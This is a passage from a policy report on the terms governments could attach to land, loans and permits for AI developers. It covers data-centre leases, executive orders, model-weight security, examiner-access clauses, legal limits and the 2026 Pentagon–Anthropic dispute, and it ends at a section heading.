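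Shares are therefore an inefficient use of the acceptance limit. A dollar of stock costs the owners at least a dollar and gives the public a dollar, while inspection can be worth far more to the public than it costs the company. A government that has to choose should secure the safety conditions first, then ask for a small warrant with any room left under the limit. If it asks for shares first, the developer has good reason to offer them in place of inspection.

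## Conditions on land, power and permits

Loan guarantees and public shares for AI developers remain proposals, but the US government is already leasing land to data-centre companies and speeding up their permits. It made similar deals with railroad companies in the nineteenth century and spent decades fixing the problems they caused.

Under the Pacific Railway Act of 1862, the government gave railroad companies alternate square miles of public land along their routes and lent them money for 30 years at low interest. The companies sold the land to settlers at prices the railroad itself had pushed up, and borrowed again from private investors against the same assets. As Tom Wheeler's article for Brookings points out, the government required low rates for its own freight and passengers as a condition of this support. Farmers got no such protection, and in a town with one railroad they might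 pay twice as much per ton for a short haul to Chicago as other shippers paid for a longer haul on a route where railroads competed.

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to stop this kind of discrimination. Ten years later the Supreme Court ruled that the Commission had no power to set rates, and Congress did not grant that power until 1906.

Terms for federal data-centre sites would not reach most data centres, which stand on private land. The railroad land grants in Wheeler's comparison had a similar limit. Federal grants supported less than a tenth of the railroad mileage that Americans built, and companies without grants exploited captive customers too. Better terms in 1862 would have helped farmers along the Union Pacific decades sooner, but Congress would still have needed a law to protect other railroads' customers.

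### Two executive orders

On 14 January 2025, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It required the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each where companies could build frontier AI data centres, and to write a list of terms into the leases. President Trump revoked it on 23 July, apparently before either department had signed a lease under it. His replacement, Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), contains none of the terms in the middle column below.

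| Subject | January 2025 order | Announced for federal sites since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Company follows federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security | No specific term |
| Model testing | Company signs an agreement with CAISI's predecessor to evaluate models at the site | No term |
| Electricity | New clean power that matches the site's use hour by hour | New power, mostly from gas |
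| Costs | Company pays for grid work, environmental reviews, dismantling and a market rent | Company pays for grid work |
| Labour | Departments weigh wages, apprenticeships and union agreements when choosing a bidder | Job forecasts |
| Computing for others | Company plans how to offer spare capacity to small firms on equal terms | Oak Ridge bidders invited to support the national laboratory there |
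| Investors | Company reports its sources of money; government can exclude some | Checks on foreign ownership at Oak Ridge |
| Chips | Company buys some American-made chips, or plans to | No term |

The leases may contain terms that the Energy Department has not announced.

Several of the January terms were weaker than they look. The testing agreement was to be a memorandum of understanding, which usually cannot be enforced in court. The company had to plan for sharing its spare computing power, but the order did not specify how much. Labour standards were a factor in choosing who won a site but were not among the lease terms. Either department could leave out a term it thought contrary to national security or the public interest. The security requirement was firmer, since the Defense Department was supposed to back it with regulations and penalties within a year.

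The July order mostly sets out what companies will receive. A data-centre project may get federal land, faster reviews and financial support if it needs more than 100 megawatts or its sponsor commits at least $500 million. Federal loans and grants that cover less than half of a project's cost will normally not trigger an environmental review. The order does not stop officials from negotiating over model security in a lease, but it does not require them to do so.

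The January order required a lot at once, including full operation by the end of 2027 on round-the-clock clean power, and people who favour the July approach would say that these terms slowed construction. But the sites chosen since then will not meet that date either. The first buildings in Ohio are due in 2028, according to Baxtel's *SB Energy*, a page in a data-centre directory, and the Kentucky campus is due in 2031. These are very large projects, so their dates do not rule out some delay from the January terms. They do suggest that power and equipment would have limited the pace of construction anyway.

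### What companies have agreed to at federal sites

In Ohio, SB Energy has promised to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission lines and substations. The Department of Energy says the project will have its own electricity rate, so that it pays for new lines and power plants whether or not it uses them. The project will offer surplus power to the grid, and in emergencies it will cut its own use or supply backup power. SB Energy also agreed to spend $40 million on nearby communities, less than 0.01% of what the campus may cost.

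These promises follow the president's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. According to the Department of Energy's *Powering America’s AI Future*, technology companies that make the pledge must supply or buy new power, pay for grid upgrades, negotiate separate rates, invest in local jobs and help grid operators keep the system reliable.

The Kentucky deal follows the same model. Brookfield, an investment company, will develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus on the Paducah site, and NextEra will build two gigawatts of gas power and a large set of batteries. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the investment at more than $100 billion. State regulators must still approve the power contract.

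South Carolina is further behind. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) announced in July that the contractor Amentum had won the right to negotiate a lease at Savannah River, and stressed that this was not a final award. Hellbender Press' *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (2026) reported that the Energy Department received bids for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but turned them down for now so that it could finish its leases in Ohio and Kentucky. Since the department is turning bidders away, it can probably ask for more than grid upgrades.

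The failed Oak Ridge competition left behind a useful document. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) sets out general terms for a lease:

- The company cannot sublet or transfer the site without written approval, which the department may refuse "for any justifiable reason".
- Officials can enter at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency.
- The company must report changes in foreign ownership or control within 15 business days. The department can end the lease if it finds a serious security risk that the company cannot fix.
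- The company pays for utilities and site preparation, and posts a bond to cover demolition and restoration.

The right of entry lets officials walk through the building, but they would need the audit access described earlier to learn much about the models running there. The security reviews continue for the life of the lease, so the department could add model security to them without creating a new procedure.

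Lease renewals are another opportunity to set conditions. In Idaho, the department proposed initial leases of ten years or more, with renewals only after a formal review, according to Holland & Knight (2025). By then, a company with billions of dollars of buildings on the land would find it very hard to leave, so it will want the renewal terms in writing before it builds.

### What AI Now would ask for

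AI Now's conditions are much more demanding than the pledge. Its AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* would apply them to every data-centre project that receives federal money, tax relief or faster permits:

- Grid costs: the data centre pays for all the transmission, generation and financing needed to serve it.
- Energy: it runs at every hour on new, local, renewable power. Gas, oil, nuclear power and diesel generators are all forbidden.
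- Labour: it hires local staff directly, pays a living wage, lets unions organise and covers at least half of health insurance premiums.
- Buybacks: companies cannot buy back their own shares for a set period.
- Pay: no senior executive of a company that builds, finances or operates the data centre earns more than $5 million a year, including shares, until strong regulations are in place.
- Reporting: the company publishes its owners, water use, energy use, emissions and workforce, with most of the figures updated monthly.

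AI Now also wants companies to obey local planning decisions and give up local tax breaks, and would claw back support from those that break the terms.

The energy condition would rule out the Ohio, Kentucky and South Carolina projects as planned, since all three depend on gas. It is also stricter than the January order, which counted nuclear power and gas plants with carbon capture as clean. Someone who mainly wants to limit emissions might prefer the January version, because nuclear plants can run when there is no wind or sun.

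A ban on buybacks would have little effect on OpenAI, which is losing money and has no profits to return to shareholders. It would matter more to Alphabet, which has spent tens of billions of dollars a year buying back its own shares.

The executives who decide whether to accept the support might well turn down a deal that was good for their shareholders, because the pay limit would cut their own pay. The usual calculation leaves out this problem. It counts only the effect on the company, which would save money, so the pay limit leaves the acceptance limit unchanged. The banks that repaid their rescue money early, in 2009, had a similar motive. AI Now's pay limit would also apply to the executives of lenders and builders.

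AI Now was writing about the harm that data centres do to their neighbours, so none of its conditions deals with what a model can do or who might steal it. Monthly water figures are useful to a town worried about its wells, but they would not help CAISI assess a dangerous model. A government could combine AI Now's reporting rules with terms on model security.

### Speed in return for protecting the weights

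Thieves could run a stolen model without its safeguards, so protecting the weights is a safety measure as well as a commercial one. This protection is closely tied to a physical site, including its locks, guards, network cables and staff.

The January order offered federal land and quick permits to companies that would meet security standards. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had suggested a similar trade in its 2024 series *Compute in America*, in which the government would help companies build very large data centres quickly and expect strong security in return. Security conditions fit well with help for construction, because it is cheaper to design a secure building than to rebuild one already full of chips.

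The government can also offer security expertise. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, describes five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable foreign intelligence services. Nevo and colleagues thought developers would need help from the national security agencies to reach that level. The government could use a lease to provide this help and require the company to use it.

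A developer has its own reasons to guard its model weights, but the public has stronger ones. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone steals the weights, and that a theft would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $100 billion. If better security halved the chance, it would save the developer $50 million a year on average and the public $500 million. If that security cost $190 million a year, the developer would not buy it unprompted, although the public would gain far more than that.

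### A share of the computing power

Wheeler's lesson from the railroads was that subsidised infrastructure should be open to others. For a data centre, this could mean setting aside part of its computing power for universities, small firms or public agencies.

OpenAI's own *Economic Blueprint* of January 2025 suggested that AI companies provide "meaningful amounts" of computing power to public universities, to train local workers and support research in local industries, but it gave no percentage. The Energy Department has also shown interest. It let bidders in Idaho offer it computing resources, and it mentioned in its Oak Ridge request that the laboratory would need more computing power from late 2028.

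One per cent of a one-gigawatt site is ten megawatts, enough to run about 5,000 advanced chips. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity, or roughly $13 billion per gigawatt a year. At that rate, ten megawatts would cost about $130 million a year. Construction costs give a similar figure. The Kentucky campus will cost about $56 billion per gigawatt, including its power supply. One per cent of that, spread over the five years or so that chips stay useful, is about $110 million a year before electricity and profit.

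Giving outside users only the hours that the developer did not need would be far cheaper, since the main cost would be electricity, at perhaps $5 million a year. The January order took roughly this approach, since it covered only capacity not reserved for training frontier models. But developers are short of computing power, so there might be few idle hours, and a university could not plan a long experiment around them.

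The share would help AI safety most if some of it went to outside researchers who test models or study how they work. Giving all of it to local start-ups would provide an ordinary economic benefit.

In Britain, the state instead supplies computing power to developers. Its Sovereign AI fund invests in British start-ups and gives them time on national supercomputers, which have more than 5,500 AI chips, about 1 per cent of the number at a one-gigawatt site. Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* (2026) says this capacity should grow twentyfold by 2030. The fund also offers government contracts, ten fast-tracked visas per company and £250 million of cloud credits.

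Sovereign AI advertises no conditions in return, though its grants for datasets and laboratories favour projects that also help other British start-ups. It could easily add some, because a government that owns the computers can allocate computing time month by month and stop if a company breaks its terms, which is much simpler than recovering a grant. However, the fund serves young companies, and the leading developers need many times more computing power than Britain could lend them.

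### What the terms would cost

The table estimates the cost of several conditions for a company that builds and uses a one-gigawatt site. Yearly costs are discounted at 9 per cent and run for ten years unless the table gives another period. The grid figure comes from Ohio, where $4.2 billion of lines will serve ten gigawatts. The delay figures use the data centre from the earlier permit example. That data centre was worth $4 billion more than it cost and earned $2 billion a year.

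| Condition | Assumption | Present cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay all grid costs | $420 million of new lines; other customers would otherwise have paid half | $210 million |
| Renewable power at all hours | Opens 12 months later | $330 million to $2 billion |
| Better construction pay | 4,000 workers at $120,000 for four years; wages rise by 10 per cent | $160 million |
| Monthly reporting | Five staff at $200,000 each | $6 million |
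| Protection of weights | $500 million of equipment; $60 million a year for staff; checks that waste 1 per cent of computing time; $50 million a year saved through fewer thefts | $1.4 billion |
| 1 per cent of computing power | $130 million a year | $830 million |
| The same share, idle hours only | $5 million a year for electricity | $32 million |

The grid estimate counts only costs that the company could otherwise have passed on. It leaves out power plants, which are far more expensive, because a data centre cannot run without electricity and its owner would have had to pay most of their cost anyway. The gas plants in Ohio will cost about $3.6 billion per gigawatt, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026).

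The renewable estimate is the least certain, because buyers of large gas turbines also wait years for delivery, and solar panels with batteries can sometimes arrive sooner. The difficulty is supplying power for the last few hours of a long, dark, windless week. A condition that allowed gas for those hours would probably avoid most of the delay.

A company that pays market rent gains little from the land itself, but the site is valuable if it brings power and permits sooner. Opening a year early would be worth between $330 million and $2 billion, estimated by the same method as the delay in the table. If the benefit were $2 billion, the company could accept strong protection for model weights, but not a requirement to provide a full 1 per cent of its computing power as well. It could accept little more than the grid costs and monthly reporting if the benefit were $330 million. The department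 would therefore need to know how much time its site would save. In May 2025 even OpenAI (2025) could not yet say whether building on public land would be faster.

### When the developer is only a tenant

In Ohio, OpenAI is a tenant of SB Energy, not of the government. Its lease runs for 20 years, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nvidia reaches agreement for DOE Portsmouth data site*. SB Energy can keep a promise to pay for power lines no matter who rents the computers, but it cannot keep a promise about model weights because it does not control how OpenAI stores or copies them.

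The January order had the same gap. Its lease terms applied only to companies that signed a contract with the Defense or Energy department, so they would not have bound a tenant like OpenAI unless the landlord passed them on.

The rule on subletting could close the gap. If a lease contains the Oak Ridge clause, the department can refuse to approve a developer as a tenant until the developer accepts the security terms itself. It is probably too late to do this in Ohio, where OpenAI signed its leases in August. It may still be possible at the Kentucky campus, for which the department has not announced a developer.

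Even then, a lease applies only to its own site. The Ohio campus will cover about 3,700 acres, partly on private farmland, according to Baxtel. The Department of Energy's *CX-270956* (2026) recorded that SB Energy's affiliate had leased only about 189 acres from the government by April, although it may lease more. OpenAI also uses data centres elsewhere, such as its campus in Abilene, Texas, and could run its most dangerous models there.

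This matters little for local costs. If a developer moves to Texas, its demand for power and water moves with it, and Ohio no longer needs protection from them. It matters more for security, because a thief needs only one copy of a model. The estimate above was for a developer that kept its most valuable weights at a single site. If it kept copies at ten equally vulnerable sites and improved security at only one, the public's gain would fall from $500 million a year to about $50 million, which is less than the security would cost.

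A security condition for a federal site should cover the models run there as well as the building. The developer could promise to protect all copies of those models to the same standard, wherever it keeps them. That would cost more than securing one site, so the developer might keep its most capable models off federal land. To prevent this, the condition would have to cover all of the developer's most capable models, whether or not they run on the site.

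## Legal limits and enforcement

A security condition covering all of a developer's most capable models reaches well beyond the land in a federal lease. Whether a court would uphold it depends partly on what Congress has authorised. Its duration would depend mostly on the type of legal document that contains it, because different people can change each type.

| Document | Example | Who can change it |
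|---|---|---|
| Statute | The ban in the CHIPS Act of 2022 on some joint research with companies tied to rival states | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto |
| Regulation | The Commerce Department's rule on recovering CHIPS money | The agency, usually after months of public comment |
| Executive order | The January 2025 order on federal data-centre sites | The president, in a day |
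| Licence | A licence to run a nuclear reactor | The regulator, which must usually offer a hearing |
| Grant, loan or guarantee agreement | Intel's chip grant | The agency and the company together |
| Lease or purchase contract | SB Energy's lease in Ohio | The agency and the company together; the government can usually also cancel a purchase contract when it likes |
| Consent decree | AT&T's settlement of 1956 | A judge, usually at the request of one side |

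An executive order directs officials, and its terms bind a company only once officials write them into an agreement. President Biden's terms for federal sites ended after six months, before officials had written them into an agreement.

An agreement is more durable, but it protects the company better than the public. The company can refuse new terms and can usually sue for damages if the government breaks the agreement. If a later administration offers to drop a safety term, the company will readily agree, and citizens will probably have no right to sue.

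### What Congress has authorised

A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it, so it can attach a condition only if a law allows it to. The Energy Department, for example, can lease surplus land at its closed sites on terms it considers appropriate to promote national security or the public interest. A term requiring the tenant to protect model weights fits that wording easily, but a demand for shares in the tenant would be harder to defend.

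The Commerce Department read similar wording broadly in August 2025, when it took shares in Intel in exchange for chip subsidies. The CHIPS Act provides for grants, loans and loan guarantees, but does not mention buying shares. Defenders of the deal point to a section that lets the commerce secretary enter into "other transactions" on terms the secretary considers appropriate. Critics answer that Congress has said so explicitly when it wanted the government to own securities. The bank rescue law of 2008 required the Treasury to obtain warrants, and the pandemic relief law of 2020 allowed it to take them from airlines.

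The critics' reading seems better, since a power to set terms would otherwise let the secretary acquire almost anything. But the courts may never settle the question, because federal taxpayers generally cannot sue over government spending and Intel agreed to the deal. Intel's shareholders could sue its directors, but that case would mainly concern the directors' duties and only secondarily the CHIPS Act.

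A company that accepts a legally doubtful condition may not challenge it until the condition disrupts its business. The government's stake in Intel places little burden on the company's managers from day to day, but an AI developer with examiners in its offices would have a reason to sue the first time the examiners delayed a release. Clear authority from Congress is therefore even more important for inspections than for share ownership.

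### Conditions that reach beyond the funded activity

In 2003 Congress offered money for HIV programmes abroad on condition that each recipient adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some recipients objected that the pledge would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to two.

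Chief Justice Roberts distinguished between conditions that define what the government is paying for and conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme. Congress could stop the organisations from spending their grants on promoting prostitution, but it could not make them profess a belief as their own, because that would also keep them from saying the opposite with private money. Justice Scalia, in dissent, thought the pledge was a reasonable way to choose partners who shared the programme's aims.

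Congress has more freedom to set conditions on conduct than on speech. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court unanimously let it withhold federal money from universities whose law schools turned away military recruiters, even if the money was for other departments. The schools remained free to criticise the military.

These cases suggest that a developer could lawfully promise to protect every copy of its best models, including copies kept far from the federal site, if Congress had authorised a term that broad. It could probably also promise to publish test results for the models at the site. A promise to support a federal AI bill would be much more like the 2003 pledge. So might a promise to train all its models to express a particular view of politics, although courts have not settled how far a model's answers count as the developer's speech.

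Land-use permits have a stricter test. If a company wants to build on its own land, the government can demand money or property in return for a permit only if the demand is closely connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. The Supreme Court applied this rule to payments in 2013 and to charges set by legislatures in 2024. A county could make a data centre pay for the damage its lorries do to roads, but it would struggle to demand 1 per cent of the computing power for a local university. The Energy Department could ask for that share when leasing out its own land.

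In the European Union, the main limit is competition law. A member state must notify the European Commission of most large subsidies and wait for approval before it pays. If it pays unlawful aid, it must recover the money with interest. Ireland, for example, fought alongside Apple to keep the company's tax treatment, but lost in the EU's highest court in September 2024 and had to collect €13 billion. By contrast, an American agency can often choose to excuse a company that breaks the terms of its support.

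EU state aid rules protect competitors, so a developer that broke a safety promise would have to repay the aid only if the Commission had made that promise a condition of approval. The rules also do not apply to a guarantee sold at its full market price, because that is not a subsidy. A government that charged full price to avoid the procedure would have no subsidy to offer in exchange for safety conditions.

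### Drafting a clause on examiners' access

A weak inspection clause might require the developer to "use reasonable efforts to cooperate with appropriate government evaluations of its advanced models". A developer could turn examiners away for years without clearly breaking it. The table builds a stronger clause, one part at a time, for the developer with the $20 billion loan guarantee.

| Part | Stronger clause | What the weak clause leaves open |
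|---|---|---|
| Duty | The developer hands over incident logs and test results within five working days of a written request | What counts as cooperation |
| Models | Every model at least as capable as the best one it sells, on tests that CAISI chooses, including models it uses only internally | Which models are "advanced" |
| Verifier | CAISI, or a named substitute if CAISI stops this work for 30 days | Who decides whether the developer has complied |
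| Trigger | A breach begins on the sixth working day, unless an arbitrator has extended the deadline | When a breach begins |
| Penalties | The guarantee fee rises by 0.25 of a percentage point after 10 days and by 1.5 points after 60; after 180 days the developer repays what the guarantee has saved it | Whether a breach costs anything |
| Time limit | Five years, even if the developer repays the loan early; less if a statute imposes the same inspections | When the duty ends |
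| Enforcement | Penalties start automatically; officials can waive them only in writing, with published reasons, after 30 days' notice to Congress | Whether officials have to act |

The contract names a substitute verifier because CAISI's superiors can change its role. Semafor reported that after President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing in June, officials told CAISI to stop its similar work while they implemented the order. CAISI was testing GPT-5.6 within weeks, but in the meantime a developer with a contract that named no substitute could have argued that it had nobody to report to.

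The size of each penalty should depend on what the developer gains from the breach. Full audit access costs this developer about $279 million a year. After 60 days, a fee increase of 1.5 percentage points on $20 billion costs it $300 million, so giving the examiners full access is cheaper. The smaller increase gives it a chance to correct an honest mistake.

Concealment needs a heavier penalty than refusing examiners access, because examiners know when they have been refused but may never find out about a missing log. Suppose that hiding an incident lets a developer avoid a two-week release delay that would cost it about $77 million, and that examiners would discover one concealment in five. The penalty would then have to exceed $77 million ÷ 0.2, or $385 million, for disclosure to be cheaper on average.

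American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far larger than the harm the parties could have expected. A drafter can reduce this risk by structuring the fee increase as a lost discount. The contract would set the higher fee as the normal price and lower it in each quarter when examiners confirm they had access. Congress could also authorise fines directly.

The five-year limit allows for early repayment. A developer that expects to refinance after three years values the guarantee at about $1.5 billion, while five years of full access would cost it $1.09 billion, so it could still accept the guarantee. But once it repays the loan, it stops paying the guarantee fee, so the government can no longer raise that fee. The developer should therefore provide a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay on demand, for the whole five years. A $600 million letter would exceed both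 the penalty for concealment and what the developer could save by refusing inspections for the last two years.

The automatic start matters because federal courts seldom order an agency to enforce its rules unless Congress has clearly told it to. AI Now similarly proposes that Congress require agencies to enforce conditions on data centres, with automatic clawbacks proportional to the breach. Companies' own statements would not count as proof, so inspectors would check job claims against wage records from unemployment insurance and electricity costs against audited utility bills.

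### How earlier conditions fared

The CHIPS Act has both firm and soft conditions. One firm condition bars companies that took its money from doing joint research with, or licensing technology to, certain foreign entities when the technology raises national security concerns. Under the Commerce Department's detailed rule implementing this ban, a breach "may result in recovery of up to the full amount" of the award. The word "may" leaves even this decision to officials. Commerce does not appear to have recovered an award under the rule, so it is hard to know whether the threat changed any company's plans.

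The terms on share buybacks were much softer. Companies could not buy back shares with CHIPS money, but they could spend the grant on a factory and their own cash on buybacks. Commerce said it would prefer applicants that promised to limit buybacks. AI Now gives the example of BAE Systems, which received one of the first awards, worth $35 million. The company had bought back roughly $3 billion of shares in 2021 and 2022 and authorised another $1.9 billion in 2023.

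Applicants for more than $150 million also had to submit a childcare plan for their workers. That requirement came from the department's funding notice, not the Act, so the next administration could leave it out of new awards without asking Congress.

Wisconsin did better with the electronics manufacturer Foxconn by agreeing to pay only as the company hired and invested. In 2017 the state promised about $2.85 billion in tax credits for a $10 billion factory and 13,000 jobs. Foxconn missed its first hiring targets and received nothing for those years. In 2021 the two sides agreed on a much smaller deal, with up to $80 million in credits for 1,454 jobs and $672 million of investment.

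Local governments near the site had less protection. They had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on land, roads and water pipes, which they could not take back, but they had made Foxconn guarantee a minimum property-tax payment, whatever it built. Microsoft has since bought much of the land for data centres.

Audits of state tax breaks for data centres suggest that a company can also meet every condition without giving the public much. Virginia's main requirements were $150 million of investment and 50 new jobs, which a large data centre can easily meet. The legislature's auditors estimated in 2019 that 90 per cent of the investment would not have come without the tax break. Auditors for Georgia estimated in 2022 that 70 per cent of the investment there would have come anyway. The states compete for different projects, but such a wide gap suggests that the estimates depend heavily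 on the auditors' assumptions. A state that wanted more certainty could require something the company would clearly not have done on its own.

### Why governments seldom cancel support

Suppose a developer refuses to admit examiners after the government has guaranteed its whole $20 billion loan. If a harsh response pushed the developer into default, taxpayers would lose $12 billion. The developer knows that few officials would take that risk over a missed inspection.

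Providing support in stages gives officials a smaller threat that they could carry out. If the government has guaranteed only the first $5 billion, it can withhold the other $15 billion without losing anything it has already committed. The remaining stages are worth up to $2.9 billion to the developer, well above the $1.79 billion that ten years of full audit access would cost. This leverage shrinks with every stage and disappears with the last, so the clause also needs the fee and the letter of credit.

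The government may depend on a company's products as well as on the company staying solvent. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic's models a security risk in March 2026, it still gave itself 180 days to remove them.

Paying support in stages also has a drawback, because it gives power to whoever is in office when a payment falls due. In 2025 officials used the money they still owed Intel to obtain shares, and gave up conditions on the company's conduct.

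### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began with conditions the company had set for the government. The facts below come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025 with those limits in place. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

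On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

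The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on a supplier that might change or disable a model during a military operation. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in one operation. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a critical supplier creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

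Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI would do for surveillance when they wrote existing law. Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude existed only in the contract. The company could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor shut the model off. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The courts have split, partly because the two laws differ. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation made under a 2010 law aimed at an "adversary" that might sabotage military systems. She held that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them in public and had denied it a hearing first. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access models already in use. The day after the designation, Michael had written to Anthropic that the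 two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic could change Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and the Pentagon could not use old versions forever. On free speech, Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

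Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects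 the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The appeals court's ruling weakens the idea that a company can simply turn down a condition. The Pentagon agreement was worth perhaps $40 million in profit to Anthropic, on the earlier estimate. In the California case, Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company facing such a threat might accept terms that cost far more than the support is worth.

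In this case, officials used that power against a developer that refused to drop two limits it had adopted for safety reasons, though the power may appeal to people who want strict safety conditions. Other developers may become warier of government contracts, since accepting one could later expose them to demands they cannot safely refuse. A support agreement could reassure them by limiting what the government may do if they decline new terms. The agreement might not stop an official from using a separate power that Congress has granted, so amending the 2018 law would protect them most firmly.

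### The export controls of June 2026

The government also used export controls to put pressure on Anthropic. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use its new Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models for all users.

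The letter's stated reason was a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) attributes this to Reuters, which obtained the letter. According to Cyber Security News, the letter relied partly on a 2018 law on emerging technologies that Commerce had never before used against a commercial AI model.

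The government argues that it had to act quickly and had the power to do so. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a person abroad asks a model a question and gets an answer. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

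Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after 18 days. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added more safeguards by then. The controls may therefore have made the models safer, and they worked faster than most contracts could. But the withdrawal did not resolve the legal question, and officials could still send a similar letter to any developer.

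The timing also made it hard to tell whether the controls were meant for security or bargaining. Lutnick, the same cabinet secretary, was discussing how the government might take shares in AI companies, and Semafor suggested that the controls could be a step towards such stakes. Nothing public shows that he linked the controls to the stakes. Such suspicions would be easier to dismiss if a rule named the test a model had to pass and the official who would judge it.

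### Protecting a safety condition from the next administration

A later administration could waive a safety condition, stop paying the examiners, or use the condition to extract something unrelated. Congress can best protect against this by making the support depend on the condition. If a statute says that no developer may receive a guarantee without admitting examiners, an agency cannot drop the inspections and leave the guarantee in place. The statute should also let someone outside the agency sue. A rival developer that has accepted the same inspections would be a good candidate, because it loses money when a competitor avoids them.

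Without a statute, a state could sign the agreement as a third party, so that Washington and the developer could not amend it on their own. Ohio, for example, gives data centres tax breaks and could make those breaks conditional on the same safety duties as a federal lease. Federal officials might resist giving a state a say in matters that touch on national security, and a state could misuse its veto as easily as Washington could misuse a threat. Another option is a consent decree, which could be changed only with a judge's approval, but the government can obtain a decree only if it has a plausible lawsuit to settle.

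The letter of credit could help if an administration stopped sending examiners. An independent trustee would hold it and draw on it if nobody had confirmed the developer's compliance for six months. The developer would reasonably object to paying for the government's neglect, so the contract should name a substitute verifier that is ready to start. The developer could then avoid the draw by inviting the substitute in, which would give it its own reason to keep the inspections going.

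Inspection needs this protection more than shared safety techniques or security equipment built into a data centre do, because inspection has to continue year after year.

If nobody can change a condition, any mistakes in it will remain. Tests for dangerous behaviour go out of date within months, and a new government may have won an election partly by promising different rules. The agreement should therefore make the duty to admit examiners unchangeable for its five-year term, but let the examiners choose the tests.

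## Pricing a whole package: a worked example

A developer accepts or rejects the agreement as a whole, and examiners can do nothing at a developer that rejects it. In this example, the government offers the guarantee described earlier, on a $20 billion loan, in return for inspections, shared techniques, a step-in right and warrants. The guarantee saves the developer $600 million a year, which is worth $3.85 billion today. The government expects to lose $1.8 billion on the loan.

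The developer in this example resembles OpenAI. Its revenue is $40 billion a year, four times the $10 billion that OpenAI took in during the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. All costs run for ten years unless stated otherwise. The developer's costs are discounted at 9 per cent and the government's at 5 per cent.

### What each item costs

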